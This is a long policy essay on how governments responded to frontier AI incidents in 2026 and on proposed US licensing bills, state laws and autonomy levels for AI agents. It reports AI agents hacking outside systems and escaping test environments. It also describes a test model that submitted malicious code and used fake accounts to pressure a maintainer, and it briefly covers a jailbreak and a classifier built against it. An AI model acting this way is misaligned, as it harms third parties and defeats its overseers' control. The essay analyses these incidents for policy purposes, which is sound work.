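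*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, work on standards for later models, and find and address security risks. Anthropic's own list includes further commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order.

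Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it wrongly flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The most useful product of the episode may be a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, began drafting it because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

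- How much can the user now do that other available tools would not allow?
- How many different kinds of attack does the technique help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find the technique?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first question. If officials had had such a scale in June, they could have asked for that comparison before acting, or within a day or two afterwards. The scale would be more credible if someone other than the developers did the scoring.

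### Agents that attacked real systems

Amazon had shown what someone might get Fable 5 to do, but in July AI agents attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to.

In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised months earlier about the security of its models, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Two legal groups have since filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco under a California computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

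The other case occurred in a government test, run by AISI. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how AISI later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This shows that a model can take an action it judges harmful. The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour, because the original test had internet access switched on and the model's hacking safeguards switched off.

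AISI paused its riskiest tests. The US government responded by meeting with the leading developers on 4 August to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) connects the framework to incidents in which models "seemingly went rogue". The framework also completed work that Trump's June order had required. On the public record, the government's response to a real break-in was milder than its earlier response to a jailbreak.

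The White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the models covered and the thresholds are also secret, and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

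There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a published hacking test and an attacker could learn from the questions. But a small company needs to know whether the rules apply to it, and publishing the list of covered models would not help attackers. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release so that Congress could use it in writing legislation, and argued that government review of AI needs public oversight.

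### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and stop them from hacking into systems. An independent auditor would check whether the controls worked, and a committee of the company's board would review the reports.

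The accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). According to the accord's text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

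A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) found its powers unclear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

On 3 December the six companies met the task force and agreed on dates for what they had promised in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have had a board committee meet to review compliance.

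The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, which each company chooses for itself, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, and that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, so the deadline may require little of them, but it could require more of Nvidia or SpaceX. At best, the six companies will begin 2027 with outside auditors checking their controls, five months after the incidents that prompted the effort.

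### Does a new model now need the government's approval?

The law apparently does not require government approval before release. The June order rules out any licensing requirement, and the accord is voluntary. Yet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article about proposals in Congress, describes approval before release as the current approach, and some official conduct supports that description.

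When Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). At about the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, and the August framework lets the government review models before launch.

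None of this shows that every release needs government approval. Lutnick was describing the return of a model that Commerce had already restricted, and OpenAI received a request from officials, not an order. Early access gives officials time to object, but a developer that hears nothing may go ahead, whereas a true licence would require it to wait for approval.

Still, a developer that ignored an objection would take a large risk. Commerce has shown that it can make a worldwide release impossible within three days by restricting foreigners' access, at least for a company that can't tell which of its customers are foreign. Large developers therefore have a strong reason to get officials' agreement first. To the companies this probably feels like seeking approval, but "approval" overstates the legal position. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check how often the government has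 objected to a release or whether any company has gone ahead anyway.

### Europe's slower route

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

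The Commission has moved slowly with these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month because both had disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

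The Commission may find that the AI Act doesn't apply. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this sort of testing. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers would apply only once a model goes on sale, and the summer's agents did their damage before that stage. The opposing argument is that testing is no longer just research once an agent breaks into someone else's computers. An investigation would be a reasonable way to find out, and the companies would at least know the legal basis of the case against them.

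### The cryptography findings

In early December Anthropic and OpenAI reported a capability that neither had released. While testing new models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says they told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

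In this case, governments knew before the public did and used the time to respond. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). On 3 December the White House task force and the six companies repeated the government's assessment that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

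*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) describes a request, and there is no apparent law that would compel the companies to agree. In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

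A pause would allow time to replace vulnerable systems, which is slow work for a bank or a government department. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which supports her point. A pause at both would not stop a third developer, or a foreign one, that was close behind. She favours careful disclosure, which is close to what the companies did in December.

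### Speed, evidence and due process

The government responded fastest when it had an old legal power to hand.

| What became known | Government response | How long it took | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April | Testing agreements, then the June order | About one month, then two | None over developers; both are voluntary |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June | Export control letter | At most three days after launch | Probably the 2018 export control law |
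| Agents attacking real systems, July | Private US framework, then the accord | About one month, then two or more | None over developers; both are voluntary |
| The same kind of incident | EU questions, then planned investigations | About three months, then five | The EU's AI Act |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, by December | NSA warning and reported request to pause | Began before the companies' public statement | None apparent for the pause |

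The responses did not match the strength of the evidence. Commerce acted within days on a jailbreak that may have given attackers nothing new. Proof that agents had broken into another company's systems led to a secret framework and a promise to hire auditors. The response seems to have depended on whether an official had a power they could use. Export law covers foreigners' access to a product, so it could apply to Fable 5. It is much less useful against an agent that misbehaves inside an American company's own test.

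People who think the improvised approach worked can point out that within eighteen days Anthropic had closed the hole, CAISI had examined the safeguards and the company had made promises about future models that no statute required. Congress couldn't have passed a law in that time. Even Anthropic called the outcome a "constructive resolution". Companies also now knew that ignoring officials might bring another such letter, which probably gave the voluntary arrangements some force.

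The opposing view is that a good settlement doesn't excuse how the government reached it. Anthropic's customers lost a product overnight because of an order they couldn't read. The public couldn't test the evidence, and Commerce didn't say why it treated one company's model differently from others that could do the same thing. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, through a "durable, transparent process". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce", which seems about right because the arrangement depends on two parties staying on good terms.

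Courts might have corrected a mistake, but not quickly. The 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. The supply-chain designation did reach the courts, with confusing results. In August a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September, seven months after the designation, an appeals court upheld a parallel version under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

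The critics have the stronger argument about June, because most of what they ask for would have taken the government little time. Commerce could have restricted Fable 5 on the Friday, explained its reasons publicly the following week and compared the model with its rivals before deciding whether to continue the restriction. It could have kept the technical details of the jailbreak secret throughout. The comparison mattered most, and Anthropic's results suggest it would have ended the shutdown sooner or prevented it.

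Arbitrary action could also leave governments knowing less in the long term. If reporting a jailbreak can get a model banned, a company that finds one in its own model may prefer to fix it quietly. This doesn't seem to have happened yet. In December Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptography findings to the government before telling anyone else, even though Anthropic had lost its two best models for more than two weeks in June.

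## Should the most capable models need a licence?

In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch. Under a licensing law, Anthropic would have needed officials' approval before launching it. No American law requires such approval for AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers disclose what they know about their models' dangers. Three bills in Congress would let the federal government block a model, but only one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a full licence.

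A licence requirement keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas a power to block lets the model reach the market unless they act. Officials who are short of staff or unsure what to think will fairly often do nothing, so the choice between the two matters a lot.

### The idea since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on sale, and that models spread quickly. They concluded that a government would need safety standards, enough reporting to see what developers are doing, and some way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one of their options for enforcement.

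Interest in licensing then faded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US government came to oppose state regulation of frontier AI, while lawmakers elsewhere settled on a milder rule requiring developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they find and handle severe risks.

California's SB 1047, a stronger measure proposed in 2024, would have required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits before release, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state board would have overseen the developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) quotes his explanation, in which he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but stressed the need for evidence.

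Claude Mythos revived the stronger ideas. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They rewrote its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees that day.

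Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Schiff had announced a third, the MONITOR Act, by 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of them.

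None has become law. The current Congress ends in early January, and the next one, which Democrats will control, would have to introduce new bills.

### Which models would need a licence?

A regulator can't review every model, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to examine. The usual criteria are the computing power used in training, the size of the company and what the model can do.

Computing power is the easiest criterion to check. The most detailed federal text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore knows before it starts training whether it will cross the threshold.

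Suppose a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations today, and more efficient training cuts that by two-thirds each year. A developer would need about 1.7 × 10^26 operations next year and 0.6 × 10^26 the year after, which is below the threshold. The July text would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. That protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but it would also prevent the regulator from responding as training becomes more efficient. Compute thresholds can also cover a huge model that has no dangerous abilities.

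Revenue thresholds spare universities and start-ups that can't afford a compliance department, but a company may have a dangerous model before it has any revenue. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address this by also counting AI spending. To reach the middle tier, a "large" developer must have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI during the past three years. For the top tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory that has spent $5 billion on AI but has no revenue stays in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a report when it released a model, but would not need a safety framework or an annual audit.

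Measured capability is the licensing criterion closest to what the public cares about, but nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone has tested them. A developer that wanted to avoid a licence would also have a reason to test less thoroughly. It would probably be sensible to use compute to decide which models to test, and the results to decide which need a licence. Company size could then determine how much paperwork a licence requires.

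### What would the developer have to show?

Under the July text, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of a few things, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, an attack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

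A licensing rule that weighs a model's benefits against its risks depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. Suppose a model has benefits worth $600 million and a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. Its expected cost is $500 million, so it passes. If the chance is really 2 percent, the expected cost is $1 billion and it fails. No existing test can tell a 1 percent chance of disaster from a 2 percent one. The benefits also go mostly to the company and its customers, while the damage could fall on people who never used the model.

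In the FRONTIER Act, this test guides outside inspectors. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write standards that every covered model would have to meet. Officials would have to decide in advance what is safe enough, which is difficult, but developers would know what they had to prove.

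The bills also differ on who does the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check the developers. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, much as Anthropic has voluntarily done with METR.

The July text addresses several weaknesses of the voluntary arrangements. A verifier would need a federal licence and would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit them first. If the developer limited the verifier's access, the report would have to describe how. Only companies in the top tier, roughly five at present, would have to hire a verifier.

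OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 also assumes private assessors, with a check before release that depends on CAISI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's annotated version of the blueprint, objects that this industry of assessors would have to start from scratch. It argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. This seems right for now, provided the government can hire the testers. OpenAI's plan would also leave developers liable for severe harms, and following the rules would not automatically protect them. The annotated version argues that the other duties would have little force without this liability, but OpenAI gives it only as a principle, and someone would still have to write a workable standard.

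### Who decides, and how can a developer appeal?

In all three bills the decision lies with the Commerce Department. The July text of FRONTIER sets out a detailed procedure for blocking a model, which could apply to its training, its release or its use inside the company:

- The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
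- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must give a decision within 30 days of the request, and the government has to prove its case.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings.
- The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then on appeal. The judge may overturn it if the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. That is a fairly low bar for the government, because the judge would mostly ask whether officials reasoned properly from the evidence, and not whether they were right.

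Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation for each day it continued, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as a "present or impending" one. The risk must exist now, but the disaster need not be close. A Secretary could argue that a model which helps people write serious cyberattacks presents such a risk from the day it goes on sale.

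Anthropic's own draft proposes a similar limit, under which officials could block a release only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. This limit would have worked for Mythos Preview if Anthropic had tried to sell it to everyone in April. It would probably not have covered the Amazon jailbreak, and officials would have struggled to apply it to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A high threshold prevents shutdowns for trivial reasons, but it leaves the government without a remedy for a model that repeatedly does moderate damage.

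A licence avoids part of this problem because the developer has to make its case before release, and officials do not have to prove an emergency. Licence appeals would need different rules, because it is harder for a company to challenge a decision that an official has not yet made than an order that stops its product.

### What the states already require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

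California's strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and publish a report when they release a new model. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. These laws are about disclosure, so a developer that has published everything required can release a model even if its report alarms readers.

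The state fines are small for companies of this size. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the state laws cap them at $1 million to $3 million, whereas the June federal draft allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $700 million in annual revenue, the highest state fine is about 0.4 percent of that revenue, while a single federal violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million, or nearly 13 percent.

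### Should federal law override state laws?

The Great American AI Act combined its federal duties with a freeze on some state laws. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains that the bill would have barred states from making laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but would still have let them regulate how people used the models. The White House had already ordered the Justice Department, in December 2025, to challenge state laws that conflicted with federal policy.

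Supporters of an override want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in each state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the July bill as a single national framework. The argument for uniform rules is weak so far, because the three state laws are similar enough for a developer to file nearly the same documents in each state. It would become much stronger if a state introduced its own licence. Developers can't easily withhold a model from a single state, so one state's refusal to license it might delay its release across the country.

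The June draft lost some natural supporters because of the freeze. Progressives in Trahan's home state opposed it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

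In July, Trahan and Obernolte responded by narrowing the override to three subjects: transparency about severe risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The change won over Bullock, who called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, though he still wanted changes.

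In the same collection, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The July text would have given existing large developers a year to publish their frameworks. If the override of state laws had begun at once, California could have lost its rule a year before the federal one applied.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators still wanted to override state AI laws, and also to place a legal duty of care on developers and create a power to block unsafe models. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills would displace stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI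 Safety Legislation* (2026).

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company has $700 million in annual revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. It trained its latest model with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 March its testers find that the model can discover software flaws nobody knew about. The company plans to let its programmers use the model from the following week and to release it on 1 June.

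| Rules | When officials learn | Who can stop the release | Who can stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In the next regular risk summary, up to about three months later | No one | No one |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In the next quarterly risk summary | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | When the company seeks approval, at the latest | The regulator, by withholding approval | Possibly no one, unless officials use a separate blocking power |
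| SAFE AI Act | During government tests before internal use | The Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators test first; the Secretary can issue an emergency halt |

In California the discovery doesn't start the 15-day clock, because there has been no incident yet, such as the model escaping or someone stealing its weights. The state's emergency office may hear of the new ability in a summary of internal risks, perhaps in late May. The public would read about it on the day of release. If the company had broken its own safety framework, the state's attorney general could seek a fine but could not block the model's release.

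The July text of FRONTIER puts this company in the middle tier, so it has no permanent outside verifier and the regulator depends on what the company writes in its quarterly summary. If the company had spent $900 million on AI instead of $2 billion, it would have been in the lowest tier and would not have had to file the summary. Commerce might then have learned of the model's abilities only on 1 June, when everybody else did, and until then it would have had no reason to use its power to stop the model.

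The MONITOR Act would do better on release. If it covers the company, the model can't launch on 1 June unless independent verifiers have examined it and the government has approved it. The Act is weaker on the three months before that. Hashim and colleagues describe approval as a condition of release, so the programmers could perhaps keep using the model while the application was pending.

Only the SAFE AI Act would have officials test the model before the programmers get it. The bill would also allow limits on how quickly capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, testing would not begin until around July 2028. Until then, the government could do little more than order the emergency halt, a power it would have almost immediately.

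### Would licensing protect the big developers?

OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, and critics have suspected ever since that large developers want rules only they can afford. A company with thousands of staff can wait 60 days for approval and pay a team to write the application, but a start-up with one model and six months of cash might not survive the wait.

The tiers in the FRONTIER Act are reasonable for disclosure and audits, since the heaviest duties fall on the richest companies. They are less suitable for a true licence, because a model that can take down a power grid is just as dangerous when a small company builds it, and exempting that company would defeat the purpose. The government could reduce the unfairness to small companies by paying for the tests and promising them a quick decision.

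Private verifiers bring a different kind of capture because, unlike government testers, they depend on clients. If only about five clients must hire a verifier, losing one means losing a large part of the market, so verifiers will be tempted to be lenient. The July text would let the regulator cancel a verifier's licence if the models it had checked turned out unsafe, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that Congress would get an annual report on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. These protections are useful, but a verifier would feel the loss of a client immediately and might not lose its licence until years later, if ever.

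Some companies object to having inspectors at all. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The July text lets developers impose reasonable security rules on verifiers to protect those secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI already give outsiders access under such conditions, so the risk looks manageable.

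### Could the regulator keep up?

How well a licence works depends on how well examiners can assess the applications. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about the release check in OpenAI's blueprint, which it says "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

Suppose five developers each apply for a licence for a new model every two months. That makes 30 applications a year. If each review takes one team a month and the regulator has two teams, it can finish 24. After a year, six models would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait three months for its review to begin. Developers would complain that officials were holding back useful products, and the easiest way to clear the queue would be to approve models after a cursory review.

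Congress has given this too little thought. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates its main official, an Under Secretary for AI Security, in a single line among the definitions. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers, and criteria for when a changed model needs a new assessment. The same deadline applies to two confidential reporting systems.

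A regulator with few staff can still learn a lot if insiders are free to talk to it. The June draft included protections for whistleblowers, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill for giving them no way to report violations. Restoring these protections would be one of the least expensive ways to make the regulator better informed.

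Testing before release is still worth pursuing. There are few frontier developers, so a government team could cover them, as the Institute for Security and Technology argues. But requiring licences before the testers are in place would delay some releases and approve others without proper scrutiny. Congress could start with the few models that show the most worrying results and cover more as the regulator grows.

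### Harm before release, and from abroad

A licence for public release would not have prevented the summer's attacks on real systems, because the agents escaped during tests. Someone could also steal a model's weights while the developer was still preparing its licence application. Licensing can address such cases only if it covers developers' internal use of their models, as the SAFE AI Act tries to do.

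Developers save many versions of a model during training, and engineers need to try them out. Requiring approval before anybody opened each version would slow research badly and give officials more applications than they could handle. It might be better to require approval when a model first gets access to the internet, or when staff outside the team that built it start to use it, although this wouldn't cover an accident in the first test.

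Foreign models are harder to regulate, because an American licence has no effect on a Chinese company that publishes an open-weight model. The July text of FRONTIER would apply an emergency order to altered copies of a restricted model, but mainly to copies made by the developer or people working with it. The order would not reach someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights.

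A licence could still delay the danger. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and during that time defenders can repair their systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. American developers that want to publish their weights would also face more scrutiny, because the July text counts publishing them as a substantial change to the model, which calls for a new risk assessment.

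Once a comparable open-weight model exists, though, keeping the American one off the market protects very little. The bill is unclear about whether officials should take such models into account. Help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available", which suggests that officials should ignore abilities a free Chinese model also has. But a separate exception for public information applies only when people can get that information from somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model, which suggests the opposite. Congress should settle the question, because the same comparison with rival models undermined the government's case against Fable 5.

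### Could officials abuse it?

A government that can refuse a licence can punish a company it dislikes. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic makes this worry plausible.

The July text of FRONTIER has better protections than the June export control letter. The Commerce Secretary would have to tell the developer which conduct was dangerous and, where possible, how to fix it. Congressional committees would get a copy of the order within three days. The bill would make this procedure the only way any official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

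The bill still leaves some room for abuse. The Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have the technical staff, could not veto the Secretary's decision. An official could also avoid the procedure by giving some other reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners. No court could review a provisional order unless a final one followed, except to hear claims that the law is unconstitutional. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so the Secretary could have imposed the whole shutdown by provisional order and then let it lapse, without a judge considering whether it was justified. The order might never have become public either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders and of decisions to lift an order. Giving the developer a court hearing within a week or two would fix most of these problems.

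A full licence requirement would make it easier for a hostile official to hold back a developer. The official could leave an application unanswered while a competitor launched its model, without having to declare an emergency or write down any reasons. Any licensing law should therefore set a deadline for decisions and let the developer go to court when officials miss it.

Another design would require testing but not a licence. The developer would give the model to government testers before internal use and again before release. The testers would have perhaps 30 days, after which the developer could proceed unless officials blocked the model and published their reasons. This would catch most of what a licence would catch, and officials could not stop a model by failing to act. But if there were too few testers to finish in 30 days, dangerous models would go on sale by default, so Congress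 would have to fund enough testers before relying on this design.

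## How can the law limit what an AI system does on its own?

Even after a regulator has tested and approved a model, a company can connect it to a bank account and let it pay suppliers all night. The danger then comes largely from the company's choices, such as how much money the model can access and whether anyone checks the payments. Limits on autonomy regulate those choices. Unlike a licence for frontier models, they can also cover an ordinary model that has been given too much freedom.

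### Capability and permission

A trainee accountant may be able to send a €50,000 payment but still need a manager's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026), a proposal written for the oil company ExxonMobil, applies the same distinction to AI agents by rating each system twice. The capability level describes what the system can do, from recognising patterns (C1) through giving advice (C2), completing a set task (C3) and pursuing a broad goal in many steps (C4) to running a whole operation (C5). The "Allowed Autonomy Level" describes what the company permits it to do. The last column below applies this second rating to payments.

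| Allowed level | The person's part | What the agent may do | Managing a company's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work and calls the agent for single tasks | One small task at a time, only when asked | Reads an invoice and fills in the amount when a clerk asks |
| A2, "instructions on" | Makes the decisions and carries them out | Recommend, but not act | Suggests which invoices to pay; the clerk makes each payment |
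| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out several steps, if a person approves them or can reverse them or limit the damage | Prepares the week's payments; a manager approves them before any money leaves |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits, and handles exceptions | Pursue a goal without approval for each step, even if some steps are irreversible | Pays every valid invoice within a monthly budget and refers disputes to staff |
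| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy in advance | Run an operation within that policy, without routine supervision | Decides whom to pay and when, moves money between accounts and agrees terms with suppliers |

An agent's capability level limits its autonomy level, so an agent with capability C3 can have at most autonomy A3. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the company considers the next level down. If even A1 is too risky, the company should not use the system in its current form. Zheng and colleagues expect most real agents to stay between A1 and A3.

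The paper describes two agents already in use, each held one level below its ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4 work but runs at A3, because a badly run repair job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could run at A3 but only gives advice, because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

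This is sensible company policy, but it would need changing to work as law. The company chooses a level based on how much responsibility it will accept, yet the person who loses money may be a supplier who never agreed to the risk. A law would therefore have to set the maximum level for actions that can harm outsiders. It would also have to address the gradual loosening of controls. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms that relax an agent's confirmation rules little by little, until it has the powers of a high-risk system but only the supervision of a cautious pilot project.

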